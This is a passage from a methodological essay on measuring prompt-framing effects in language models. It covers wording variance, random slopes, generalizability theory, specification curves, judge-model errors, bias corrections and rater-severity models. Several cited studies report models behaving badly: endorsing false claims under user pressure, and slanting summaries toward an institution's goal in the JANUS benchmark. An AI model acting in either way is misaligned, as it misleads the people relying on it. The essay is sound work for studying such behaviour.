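| Consider | "Consider X as the candidate answer." | "Treat X as the correct answer." | 20.1 |

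The average effect is 30.4 points. Resampling the 100 questions gives a 95% interval of 28.4 to 32.3, which applies only to these three families. To generalise to other wordings, a researcher could treat the three effects as a random sample. Their standard deviation is 11.3 points, so the standard error of the average is 11.3/√3 = 6.5. With only three values, the 95% interval uses a t-distribution multiplier of 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives 30.4 ± 28.1, or about 2 to 58 points.

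*AfriSyCo* also resamples both the questions and the families, which gives an interval from 20.7 to 42.0. This interval is much narrower because resampling can only reuse the three observed effects. Drawing three families with replacement has 27 equally likely results, one of which is "Label" three times. That result has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the upper limit is close to the "Label" effect. The lower limit is close to the "Consider" effect for the same reason, so the interval roughly matches the range of the three observed effects.

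The paper also reports an interval of 17.5 to 43.3 from a random-effects meta-analysis. Its standard error is 6.6, almost the same as in the t-interval, so the two intervals differ almost entirely because this one uses 1.96 as the multiplier. That multiplier assumes the spread between wordings is known, but three values give only a rough estimate of it. *AfriSyCo* presents both intervals as sensitivity checks and does not claim that they cover unseen prompts.

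The t-interval also has weaknesses, since it assumes that effects are normally distributed across wordings and that the three families are a random sample, though one team wrote them all. It still gives a fair idea of how imprecisely three wordings estimate an average. If the spread stayed the same, ten families would reduce the margin from 28 points to 8, and 23 would reduce it to below 5. An interval for the effect of a single new wording is wider, from about −26 to 87 points.

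Another result suggests that such a wide range is plausible. In a separate test with follow-ups in the African languages, *AfriSyCo* paraphrased the assertive prompt in Twi, a language of Ghana. Qwen3-8B chose the named wrong option in 70.8% of 48 cases with the original wording and in 4.2% with the paraphrase. This comparison covers one model, one language and only the assertive condition, so it does not measure how the contrast changed. If the rate in the other condition stayed the same, the contrast would have fallen by 67 percentage points.

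Even text that looks like a harmless instruction can change the effect. Half of the English follow-ups asked the model to check the question independently before answering. The assertive effect was 40.2 points with that request and 20.5 points without it. A researcher who sampled many phrasings of the assertion but always included the request would have estimated the larger effect precisely, without learning that it was about half as large when the request was left out.

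### Random slopes for condition

A mixed-effects regression can handle wordings, items and language models together. The design is *crossed* when every wording occurs with every item and every language model. Let $c$ be −½ for the neutral condition and +½ for the framed one. A simple version of the regression is

$$y_{wjmcr} = \beta_0 + u_w + u_j + u_m + (\beta_1 + b_w + b_j + b_m)\,c + \varepsilon_{wjmcr}$$

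for wording $w$, item $j$, model $m$ and run $r$. The average contrast is $\beta_1$. The $u$ terms are *random intercepts*, which let some wordings, items or models have higher scores in both conditions. The $b$ terms are *random slopes*, which let the contrast itself differ.

The slopes are essential for a framing claim. A wording that raises endorsement by 15 points under both prompts has a large intercept, but the increase cancels out of the contrast. A wording that raises endorsement only under the framed prompt has a large slope. If the regression omits the slopes, the variation between wordings in the framing effect goes into the residual, where more runs appear to average it away. In the example with 6,000 runs, the reported standard error would again be about 0.8 points.

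*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises considering random slopes when the condition varies within sessions or items, but its sample code includes only random intercepts. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well language models score short answers, found that regressions with only random intercepts could give over-optimistic or unstable conclusions. In the R package lme4, the term `(c | wording)` gives each wording its own intercept and its own slope for `c`.

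These cancellations require matched pairs. If a researcher writes ten anxious prompts and ten unrelated neutral ones, differences in level no longer cancel, and the intercept variance adds to the error of the contrast. Judd and colleagues likewise distinguish stimuli that appear in both conditions from stimuli that appear in only one.

The disposition explanation predicts some of the variance in $b_j$ across items, because a latent shift moves items in proportion to their loadings. Wordings, however, should all give similar contrasts if they convey the framing equally strongly.

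### Generalizability theory

Psychologists developed *generalizability theory* to work out how much a score would change if they had chosen other raters, tasks or occasions. It divides the variance of scores into *variance components*, one for each source of variation and each interaction between sources. A *G-study* estimates the components from a pilot in which the sources are crossed. A *D-study* then uses those estimates in a formula like the one above to predict the error of designs with other numbers of wordings, models or runs.

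*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated data, in which three language models rate the politeness and appropriateness of 120 written requests, five times under each of four versions of the instructions. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.93. But the *generalizability coefficient*, which is the share of variance that reflects real differences between the requests when prompts and models also count as sources of error, was only 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

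A G-study can estimate a component badly if the pilot is small. In Kishore's example, the prompt component was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten vetted paraphrases, which should vary features irrelevant to the question. Near-identical paraphrases would make the component look too small, and ones that change the meaning would make it look too large.

The share of variance attributed to prompts can depend heavily on which prompts are admitted. Messing gave models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with four prompt variants, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Terms involving the prompt contributed 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average. Messing excluded a fifth variant because it changed the answer format. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the model gave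 an answer. Including this variant and marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%.

The share of variance that published studies attribute to prompts also depends on the outcome measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas a model gave. The 36% does not measure sensitivity to wording, because five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies such as a creative persona or a worked example.

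### The component that matters for a framing claim

All of these shares describe variation in the scores themselves. A claim that a framing has the same effect across models concerns a contrast, so the relevant components are interactions with condition:

- *Condition × wording* is variation between wordings in the contrast that all the models have in common. If "reassurance" makes every model more agreeable, it belongs here.
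- *Condition × wording × model* is variation that differs from model to model, as when a phrase affects only Qwen.

If a researcher averages the contrast over $P$ wordings and $M$ models, and makes no claim about other models, its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_{CW}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{CWM}^2}{PM} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{PMn}$$

More models reduce the second and third terms but not the first. (A claim about models in general needs a further term, $\sigma_{CM}^2/M$, which assumes that the models are independent of one another, and many are not.)

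Suppose the wording variance of 100 in the example consists of 60 for condition × wording and 40 for condition × wording × model. With one wording and unlimited runs, the standard error is 8.6 points for three models and 7.8 points for 82. Using 20 wordings with three models reduces it to 1.9 points. Wang and Zhang's 82 models therefore cannot make up for using only one pair of prompts.

Condition × wording is therefore the component to estimate first when the claim is about the average over a set of models. If the claim is that each model moves in the same direction, both components matter equally, because each model needs its own estimate. With 20 wordings, the standard error for a single model would be √(100/20), or 2.2 points.

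The *AfriSyCo* results fit this division. Each family effect is an average over seven models, so the spread between families comes mainly from condition × wording. The Twi paraphrase was tested only on Qwen3-8B, so its effect could also include a reaction peculiar to that model, and the data do not separate that reaction from the general effect of the wording.

Neither component captures an effect that all the sampled wordings share. Averaging over many wordings removes the part of the wording effect $\delta_j(w)$ that varies but leaves its average. A reaction to words for worry would therefore become part of $\theta$, however many anxious sentences the researcher samples. Kishore's simulation has a similar case in which all three models reward longer answers. This shared bias raises the generalizability coefficient because it counts as a real difference between the answers.

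### The Prompt Variant Matrix

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) varied several parts of a prompt at once to see how much they matter compared with the prompt's intended content. The study gave 13 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, two personality questionnaires: the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which covers traits such as narcissism. Each model answered as five personas, and a faithful model's answers should depend on the persona.

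Their *Prompt Variant Matrix* has five variants of each of four other components: the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the item, and the symbols for the answer options, such as 1–5 or A–E. This gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and item. For each prompt, Schwager and colleagues recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the five options. They measured the difference between two prompts by the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the least movement of probability along the scale needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other. For example, moving all the probability from "agree" to "strongly agree" is a distance of 1.

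They then calculated how much of the total variation each component explains. If $SS_T$ is the variation among all prompts, based on squared distances, and $SS_W(k)$ is what remains among prompts with the same variant of component $k$, the explained share is

$$R_k^2 = \frac{SS_T - SS_W(k)}{SS_T}$$

The *artifact share of explained variation* adds up the shares for the four components that should not matter and compares them with the share for the persona:

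$$\text{ASV} = \frac{\sum_{k} R_k^2}{\sum_{k} R_k^2 + R_{\text{persona}}^2}$$

On the Big Five, answers to supposedly equivalent prompts differed by an average distance of 0.50 to 1.05, depending on the model. In most models, changing the task instruction or option symbols affected answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. The persona explained almost none of the variation in answers in the smallest models and more in the larger ones, but even at 14 billion parameters, the artifact share exceeded 50% for some items. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artifact share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

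The 50% mark has limited meaning because the formula compares four components with one. If the persona explained 20% of the variation and each of the others 6%, the artifact share would be 24/44, or 55%, even though the persona explained more than three times as much as any other component. The share also depends on how different the personas are. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may say too little about the traits in question, which would inflate the share. Some variants may also not be equivalent. One rewording changes a persona who puts off financial reviews into someone under "economic pressure".

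The artifact share has a larger problem when applied to framing. If switching from numbers to letters raises every persona's answers by half a point, the artifact share rises but the differences between personas stay the same. Those differences change only if persona and prompt format interact. Schwager and colleagues left interactions out of their decomposition, though they noted that interactions account for much of the unexplained variation. A researcher with a matrix like this could instead calculate the contrast between two personas, or two framings, under each of the 625 prompts and examine how much it varies.

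Schwager and colleagues did not test larger models, so the results may not extend to them. They also read the probabilities at the position where the answer should begin, and other researchers have found that these often disagree with the answer a model goes on to write. Written answers might vary less. Most of the models put roughly 10% to 15% of the probability on text that was not one of the options, but this does not explain the variation, because Qwen3-8B put only 0.1% there and still had an average distance of 0.63 on the Big Five.

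### Specification curves

To make a *specification curve*, a researcher lists the defensible ways to run a study, gets an estimate from each, and plots the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one shown below it. This method does not require the wordings to be a random sample. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) contains a curve of 4,392 analyses that AI agents ran on one survey dataset about immigration and welfare. No single choice fully separated the positive estimates from the negative ones.

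Crainic, Yee and Koh applied the method to prompts in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*. Six models played survey respondents and answered three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. The study used 600 specifications, drawn from 2,592 possible combinations of model, persona, question framing, system prompt tone, temperature and number of examples. The partisan gap went in the same direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. On gun control, question framing accounted for 16% of the variance and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model accounted for the most variance.

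The answers were consistent across prompts but inaccurate. On the well-posed questions, the models' partisan gaps were 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as those in the real survey.

Specification curves help show which choices change a result, and they can reveal combinations that an average would hide. But the 95% describes the specifications on the list, not the probability that a new prompt would agree. All three *AfriSyCo* families showed a positive effect, which is 100% consistency. Yet if half of all possible wordings had a negative effect, three chosen at random would still all be positive one time in eight. Combining those three families with 200 settings for temperature, persona and format would produce 600 points on a curve but still cover only three wordings of the assertion.

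## Scorer errors that differ between prompt conditions

Sampling more wordings doesn't remove an error that the scorer makes under all of them. If anxious prompts draw out sympathetic replies and the scorer counts sympathy as agreement, every anxious wording will show the same false increase in agreement. Epidemiologists call this *differential misclassification*. For example, a diagnostic test that makes different errors in two groups can make a disease look more common in one of them. To find such an error, researchers have to check the scorer separately in each condition.

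### How scoring errors become an effect

Recall that a scorer with a miss rate of $m$ and a false-positive rate of $f$ turns a true rate $t$ into a recorded rate of $t(1-m) + (1-t)f$. Subtracting $t$ gives the scorer's signed error:

$$b = f(1-t) - mt$$

False positives raise the recorded rate, and misses lower it. Since the recorded rate in each condition is $t + b$, the measured contrast differs from the true one by

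$$b_{\text{framed}} - b_{\text{neutral}}$$

Suppose a model endorses 30% of false claims with or without a framing. The scorer catches 95% of endorsements in both conditions, but it wrongly counts 3% of the other responses as endorsements under the neutral prompt and 18% under the framed one, perhaps because the framed replies are warmer.

| Share of all responses | Neutral | Framed |
|---|---|---|
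| True endorsements | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Endorsements counted correctly | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Other responses counted wrongly | 2.1% | 12.6% |
| Recorded endorsements | 30.6% | 41.1% |
| Signed error (points) | +0.6 | +11.1 |

The recorded effect is 10.5 points, and scorer errors account for all of it. The scorer still judges 91% of responses correctly across the two conditions combined, so the problem would not be visible from its overall accuracy.

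Errors that occur at the same rates in both conditions cannot create an effect, but they shrink a real one. If $m$ and $f$ do not change, the measured contrast is

$$(t_{\text{framed}} - t_{\text{neutral}})(1 - m - f)$$

The second factor is *Youden's J*, usually written as sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity is the share of endorsements the scorer correctly labels as endorsements ($1-m$), and specificity is the share of other responses it correctly labels as non-endorsements ($1-f$). J is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses at random.

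*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example from product testing. A judge model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a J of 0.85, so it would record a true effect of 20 points as 17. If the judge is also three points less sensitive to responses from the new version of the product, a true improvement of 2.0 points becomes an apparent decline of 0.25. Scoring more responses would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

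Shrinkage can also make models seem to differ in how strongly they respond to a framing when the true effects are equal. If J is 0.85 for model P's responses and 0.50 for model Q's, a framing effect of 20 points in both will appear as 17 points in P and 10 in Q.

### Crayton's audit

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) measured these errors using responses from six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 4 Maverick, to 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Each question appeared in six conditions, some of which included a follow-up prompt that pressured the model, for example by insisting that a film was real. The outcome was whether the response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject.

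The automatic scorer applied fixed rules and sent ambiguous responses to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. As Crayton points out, a framing can bias a two-stage scorer just by making more responses ambiguous. Suppose the rules make no errors, but the language model overcounts by 10 percentage points among the responses it handles. If it handles 10% of neutral responses and 40% of framed ones, the scorer overcounts by 1 point in the neutral condition and 4 points in the framed condition, which adds 3 points to the contrast.

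To check the scorer, Crayton had another language model, Mistral Large 3, label 288 responses, 48 from each condition. The scorer agreed with 92% of these labels. Its F1 score, which falls when a scorer misses cases or flags too many, was 0.916 out of 1. The errors were spread unevenly across conditions.

| Condition | False positives | Misses | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 (33.3%) | 0 of 27 | +14.6 |
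| Soft cue | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | 3 of 10 | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 (4.0%) | 0 of 23 | +2.1 |
| Existence | 3 of 32 (9.4%) | 1 of 16 | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 (17.9%) | 0 of 20 | +10.4 |
| Authority | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 0 of 28 | +2.1 |

These rates are rough because each is based on at most a few dozen responses. The false-positive rates did not differ significantly across the six conditions (p = 0.105), so this audit alone does not show that the scorer's errors depended on the condition.

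A second audit tested the contrasts directly, using 300 model-question pairs, each with responses to the same four follow-ups. The neutral follow-up asked the model to reconsider. The certainty follow-up expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, and the confidence follow-up also stated that the subject existed and asked for an answer without hedging. The fourth told the model to assume the subject existed and answer directly. Mistral Large 3 and a second rater, MiniMax M3, labelled all 1,200 responses.

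| Contrast (points) | Automatic scorer | Mistral (95% interval) | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty − neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence − neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence − assumed existence | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

Compared with Mistral's labels, the scorer overstated the effect of certainty by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). The remaining 2.3 points are compatible with no effect. The other two contrasts kept their direction under both raters.

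Both reference raters are language models, so these results show where the scorer and the raters disagree, but not which of them is right. The raters gave different labels to only 57 of the 1,200 responses, but they could be making the same errors. The scorer's measured error also depends on the rater. For the confidence contrast, the scorer was 4.3 points too high by Mistral's labels but only 0.6 points too high by MiniMax's. Crayton collected no human labels and describes every conclusion as conditional on the Mistral rater.

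Even so, the matched design is the right one for a framing study because it tests the number that the researcher will report, comparing the measured contrast with a reference contrast on the same cases. It takes many ratings (2,400 in this audit), but comparing false-positive rates also takes large samples. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions requires about 292 reference-negative responses per condition, meaning responses that the reference rater labels negative.

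The audit sample also has to resemble the study's responses. Crayton ran a third audit of 550 responses that deliberately included many difficult ones, and the F1 score was only 0.669. Difficult cases help show how a scorer fails, but the scorer's error rate on them does not represent the whole study.

Auditing the labels cannot fix a comparison whose conditions ask for different things, even if every label is correct. A model told to assume that a film exists is following instructions when it describes the film, but the same description under the neutral prompt is an unsupported claim.

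### A judge that counted reports as errors

A scorer can also follow its instructions and still measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) studied teams of three AI agents that planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent received everything its teammates wrote. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then listed which of six facts each output contradicted.

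The average share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them. This could mean that the booking agent's error spread to its teammates, or that the judge flagged teammates for pointing the error out. The judge's instructions counted any statement incompatible with the facts. If a planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge could flag the planner even though it had correctly reported a teammate's mistake.

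Rodrigues had three new judges from different companies label each fact in the saved outputs. The judges distinguished wrong values that an output asserted from those it attributed to another source. When both counted as errors, sharing messages raised the error rate by 0.200. When only assertions counted, the change was −0.021, with an interval from −0.046 to 0.004. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates in the message-sharing condition, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, and one gave the correct destination. Rodrigues has withdrawn an earlier claim that sharing messages spread the error.

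There is strong evidence that the large increase came from reported errors, but the remaining effect is less certain. Only ten trials used message sharing, and no human has checked the labels yet. In a later experiment with 40 trials per condition and two Claude judges, the change in asserted errors was −0.051 when both judges had to agree that an error was asserted and +0.016 when one judge was enough.

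The same confusion could arise in the constructed example, where the reply "Many people think antibiotics cure a cold, but they don't" contains the false claim without endorsing it. If anxious prompts lead a model to restate the user's belief before correcting it, a scorer that looks for the claim will count more replies as endorsements. A new judge with the same instructions would not help, since Rodrigues's new judges reproduced most of the original increase when they counted every mention.

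### Judges that do not know the condition

In clinical trials, the people who assess patients often do not know who received the treatment, because their expectations could affect the assessment. Researchers can similarly *blind* a judge model by giving it the response without the text that differs between conditions.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested what happens without this precaution. A model answered a question, read the views of six named people, and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer twice, once with the six views visible and once without them. Since the answer was the same, any systematic difference between the ratings came from what the judge had read.

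As a judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when it could see six correct views and lower ratings when it could see six wrong ones. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse. A researcher who let one of these judges see the views could therefore overstate or understate the effect of the views, depending on the judge.

In the constructed example, a blind judge would need the user's claim and the model's reply, but not the sentence about anxiety. But blinding would be incomplete if the reply began "I can tell you're worried." To check, the researcher could ask the judge to guess the condition from the reply and see whether the judge's guesses are better than chance.

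Blinding also does not prevent errors caused by the response itself. A judge that mistakes sympathy for agreement will do so whether or not it knows the user was anxious. Rodrigues's original judge received only the facts and a single output, and still produced the false increase.

Blinding also does not make a judge accurate. Guerra and colleagues found low agreement among four blind judges, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). They also had judges use a five-point scale to rate answers known to be right or wrong. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32 when the judges had no answer key, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when they had one. Studies of dispositions such as sycophancy often have no answer key, so their judges work under the harder condition.

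### Correcting for known error rates

If an audit gives the scorer's error rates, a researcher can reverse the formula for the recorded rate. With $r$ as the recorded rate, the *Rogan–Gladen correction* is

$$\hat{t} = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f}$$

Correcting the rates removes the false effect in the earlier example, where there was no true effect. The corrected rates are (0.306 − 0.03)/0.92 = 0.30 for the neutral prompt and (0.411 − 0.18)/0.77 = 0.30 for the framed one.

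This correction works only if it uses each condition's own error rates. Suppose the researcher audits the scorer under the neutral prompt and applies those rates to both conditions. The framed rate then becomes (0.411 − 0.03)/0.92 = 0.414, and the false effect grows from 10.5 points to 11.4.

Crayton applied the correction to the contrast between confidence and neutral, using separate error rates for each condition from the 288-response audit. The estimate fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The false-positive rate for the confidence condition was based on only five errors in 28 responses. This gave a corrected rate of 40%, but three errors would have given 45% and eight would have given 31%. The correction also assumes that the scorer makes errors at the same rates in the audit and in the 300 matched cases. Mistral had labelled all the matched cases, so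 the 7.0-point contrast calculated directly from its labels was the better estimate.

A scorer's error rates can differ between models as well as between prompt conditions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

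| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The uncorrected verdicts favoured the wrong model, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake much larger. Correcting with separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful, because the correction divides by J, which was close to zero.

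PPI++, a form of *prediction-powered inference*, was the only method that got the direction of the difference right, though its interval just missed the true value. It averages a small set of trusted labels, then adjusts that average by how much the judge's average score differs between the remaining responses and the labelled ones. When the judge is uninformative, the method gives this adjustment little weight and relies on the labels.

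Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models. However, a small difference does not guarantee that a correction with shared error rates will be accurate. On mathematics questions judged by Gemma 4 31B, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. The correction still put Gemma 5.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

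In a framing study with several models, the scorer's error rates could depend on both the model and the condition. Three models and two conditions would then require six sets of error rates. An audit of 288 responses would provide 48 for each set, the same number that was too few for Crayton's correction.

### Changing the judge

A cheaper test is to rescore the same responses with a different judge and see whether the contrast changes. Let $C$ be the true contrast, and let $B_{\text{old}}$ and $B_{\text{new}}$ be the amounts by which each judge distorts it. The true contrast cancels:

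$$(C + B_{\text{new}}) - (C + B_{\text{old}}) = B_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}}$$

This is a *difference in differences* because each contrast is a difference between two conditions. A result of zero means that the judges distort the contrast equally, so they may both be making the same mistake. In Shin and colleagues' study of distressed users, the two judges' distortions differed by only about one point.

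*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) used a judge swap to answer a narrower question. Its benchmark has 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. A model summarizes all six, either neutrally or for an institution with a goal such as increasing enrolment in an insurance plan. One summary described an annual maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900". A judge model, Qwen3-8B, scored each sentence as favouring the goal (1), neutral (0) or working against it (−1). Giving the model a goal raised the average score in all 12 model configurations, by 0.202 overall.

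Some of the summaries came from Qwen models, the same family as the judge, and the judge might have scored these differently. Giannouris and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.1 70B rescore the summaries from two models.

| Source of the summaries | Effect with Qwen judge | Effect with Llama judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.294 | +0.109 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.234 | 0.315 | +0.081 |

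If the Qwen judge had distorted the effect for its own family, changing the judge should have affected the two rows differently. The difference between the changes was 0.029, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.096. Giannouris and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of family bias, but the interval still allows a bias about half the size of the original effect for Qwen3-8B.

For a framing claim, the comparison within each row is more important. The measured effect was 59% larger with the new judge for Qwen's summaries and 35% larger for Llama's. If the effect has one true size on this scale, at least one judge was wrong by 0.05 or more on Qwen's summaries. Alternatively, the two judges may have different thresholds for calling a sentence favourable. Either way, changing the judge changed the measured size of the effect but not its direction.

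Giannouris and colleagues also had two annotators compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair had the institutional goal. The annotators chose the goal-directed summary as more misleading in 56% of judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, compared with 14% on the 25 pairs with the lowest. This supports the scores more directly than agreement with another language model would, but the pairs came from the two extremes and provide little evidence about the accuracy of scores in between.

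### Rater severity in Rasch models

When several judges rate the same responses, a *many-facet Rasch model* can separate how strict each judge is from what it is rating. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to study nine language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness. The model predicts the odds that a rater chooses category $k$, such as "strongly agree", over the category just below it:

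$$\log \frac{P(\text{category } k)}{P(\text{category } k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_i - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful comment $n$ is, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on question $i$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for category $k$. The *severity* $\alpha_j$ is how reluctant rater $j$ is to give high ratings. A rater that is equally severe in both conditions lowers the log-odds by the same amount in each, so its severity cancels when the conditions are compared in log-odds.

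*Differential rater functioning* occurs when a rater's severity depends on what it is rating. In a framing study, a researcher can account for this by subtracting another term, $\beta_{jc}$, which represents how rater $j$'s error differs in condition $c$. For a yes-or-no rating, a judge that is half a log-odds unit more lenient under the framed prompt would score a true rate of 30% as 41%, much as in the earlier example with no true effect.

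Sachdeva and Boudol found such differences in two tests of nine models used as raters. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly stricter, lowering their odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent categories by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. The comments were the same in both orders, so their hatefulness could not explain the change. In the second test, severity also varied with the group that a comment targeted. For 82 of 126 combinations of model and group, it differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected.

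The second test depends on a fixed reference. Sachdeva and Boudol took each comment's hatefulness from a model fitted to human ratings, so a bias among the human raters would look like an opposite bias in the language models. A framing study has the same difficulty, because the responses differ between conditions. If every judge becomes more lenient under the framed prompt, the model cannot distinguish this from a real change in the responses unless the researcher trusts at least one rater. Without one, the analysis shows only which judges change relative to the others. (The equivalent problem for items rather than raters is differential item functioning.)

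The study rated comments written by people, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how large these effects are for model responses under different prompts.

### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artifact?

Some researchers suspect that scoring errors explain much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompts. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the traditional scoring method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options. The alternative method used a judge model to compare the model's written answer with the correct one.

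On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the traditional method. The standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

A judge that marked nearly everything correct would also produce stable scores, so Hua and colleagues asked people to grade 600 answers from each benchmark. The human grades closely matched the judge's. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, careful rules that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so stability doesn't require a language model as the judge.

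Individual answers can still change between templates while average accuracy holds steady, if some improve and others get worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human graders reached the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of questions. The traditional method also measures option probabilities rather than written answers, so some of the sensitivity it found may be real instability in those probabilities. This possibility also applies to the Prompt Variant Matrix.

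In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) reply that the judge is also sensitive to prompts. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks: checking facts, rating the coherence of summaries, choosing the more relevant passage and choosing the better response. Each judge received every item with two wordings of the instruction, such as asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". They also ran each wording twice so they could subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency from the effect of rewording.

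Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss passed the threshold Bellibatlu and colleagues had set for practical importance. Agreement on coherence, rated from one to five, fell about three times as much as on the next most affected task. In an earlier version of the benchmark, one template reversed the meaning of the answers, and this scoring artifact inflated disagreement for every judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark.

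The two studies are more compatible than they first appear, because Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instructions the same while they changed the tested model's prompt. A judge's sensitivity to its own instructions therefore could not produce differences between templates. They also got almost the same results on ARC-Challenge when they replaced the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini. Their judge had the correct answer to compare against, unlike the judges in JudgeSense. For questions with an answer key, Hua and colleagues make a strong case that poor scoring exaggerated prompt sensitivity.

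That argument is much weaker for framing effects on sycophancy or cooperation. Hua and colleagues changed the format of factual questions, not the situation the prompt described, and judges of these behaviours usually have no answer key. Some framing effects also remain under exact-match scoring, as Parikh found with tag questions.

JudgeSense gives researchers a reason to vary the judge's instructions as well as the tested model's prompt. Even when the judge's instructions are the same for every condition, they can distort the comparison if they lead the judge to misscore one condition's style of response. Rewording them is an easy way to look for this. With two Claude judges and six versions of the judging prompt, Rodrigues's estimates of the change in asserted errors ranged from −0.115 to +0.025, although the lowest figure mostly reflects judge replies that were cut short.

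## What counts as a respondent when the subjects are language models

Reliable scores from well-sampled wordings don't show whether a framing shifted one disposition or several unrelated habits. Psychometric models address this by checking which items rise and fall together across respondents. Each respondent in a survey of people is a person, but in a study of language models a respondent could be a model, a model with particular settings, a persona or a single session, and the choice determines what the results describe.

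Whatever the respondents are, they must differ on the disposition. Under the measurement model, if the errors on different items are independent, the covariance between items $j$ and $k$ across respondents is

$$\text{Cov}(y_j, y_k) = \lambda_j \lambda_k \,\text{Var}(\eta)$$

Researchers estimate the loadings from these covariances. If every respondent has the same $\eta$, its variance is zero, so the covariances are zero and no amount of data is enough to estimate the loadings. The three language models in the constructed example, P, Q and R, are also far too few respondents to fit a one-factor model of the six items, which has six loadings and six error variances to estimate.

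### Four kinds of respondent

| Respondent | Why scores differ | Claim the data can support |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training and design | A disposition distinguishes these models from one another |
| Configuration of a model | Settings such as temperature or reasoning effort | Changing the settings moves certain behaviours together |
| Persona | The description in the prompt, and how the model acts on it | The model portrays different people in a consistent way |
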